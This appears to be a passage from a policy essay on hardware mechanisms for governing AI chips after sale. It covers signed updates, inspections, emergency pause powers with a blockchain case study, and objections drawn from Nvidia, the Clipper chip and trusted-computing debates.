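Signatures protect users only if the hardware actually enforces them. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make a security processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors disagreed. They also want inspectors to test a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of 1,000 compromised devices.

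The new rules wouldn't reach chips made without the device. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of these older chips, followed by inspections and, where possible, refitting. A country with its own chip factories could still stop including the device, so governments would still need to maintain their agreement.

### Emergency powers that expired too early

Balancer, a blockchain trading system, is a practical warning about expiry dates. Its users deposit cryptocurrency in shared pools run by automatic programs. Its developers could pause some pools for a fixed period after launch, but that power then expired so that nobody could interfere with the pools.

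In November 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in these pools. Elem and Talmon (2026) report in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* that nobody could stop the attack in older pools, because their pause period had ended before anyone fixed the flaw. The team paused newer pools of a similar type and contained the loss.

The power to repair security flaws in a chip should last as long as the chip does, but the power to add new restrictions can expire much sooner. Independent reviewers would have to check each repair, because the people who sign updates could otherwise add a restriction and call it a security repair.

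In Elem and Talmon's model, a permanent emergency power also makes people trust a system less, even if nobody ever uses it. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that an attacker exploits a flaw in a group of chips, causing $1 billion of harm without a pause and $100 million with one, including the disruption. The power to pause then saves an expected $18 million a year. Signers should give it up only if the distrust it causes costs more than that, for example in lost sales. MakerDAO, another blockchain system, retired its emergency shutdown, partly because of the risk that someone would trigger it maliciously, according to Elem and Talmon.

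A study of 52 emergency interventions found that small groups of key holders typically contained an attack in about 30 minutes, while delegated councils took 60 to 90 minutes and full votes took days or weeks. Councils succeeded in 54 percent of cases and key holders in 38 percent, but there were only nine council cases and the emergencies differed. A council would usually be fast enough for chips, since a large training run takes months. A stolen signing key would need a faster response, so any two of five signers should be able to suspend new updates for a few days.

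### Objections to control after sale

David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that an off-switch in a chip would help hackers and hostile governments. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and the company denied that its chips had back doors. Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing off-switches, but its argument is sound. A hospital or power company that depended on AI chips would have good reason to avoid ones that a foreign government could disable. Tools that only report a chip's location carry much less of this risk.

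Resellers worry about the burden on honest customers. An executive at an American company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new export rules risked "vilifying an entire region", though the company would use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

The Clinton administration proposed a similar scheme in the 1990s. Its Clipper chip would encrypt phone calls but let investigators with legal authority decode them, and two agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation opposed it as a threat to privacy, and the government abandoned it after few people bought the devices. Neither agency could decode a call alone, but both belonged to the executive branch, so splitting the key gave little protection against the government itself.

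Datacenter chips reveal less about individuals than phone calls do, and a chip's location reveals very little. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that licence renewal could depend on reports of a chip's activity, which might expose customers' work. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power and threats to personal privacy among the main risks of compute governance. A licence should require only the facts needed to enforce its terms, and the chip should calculate them without sending the underlying data to the signers.

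The Electronic Frontier Foundation raised a more basic objection in Seth Schoen's *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003), which warned that security hardware could enforce other people's wishes against a computer's owner. Schoen proposed letting owners override it. An export control that owners could override would be useless, so governments can't fully satisfy both owner control and export enforcement. They can limit the conflict by exempting personal computers, publishing the rules before sale and letting owners appeal when signers refuse a renewal. The chip should keep working at its reduced level while an independent body hears the appeal.
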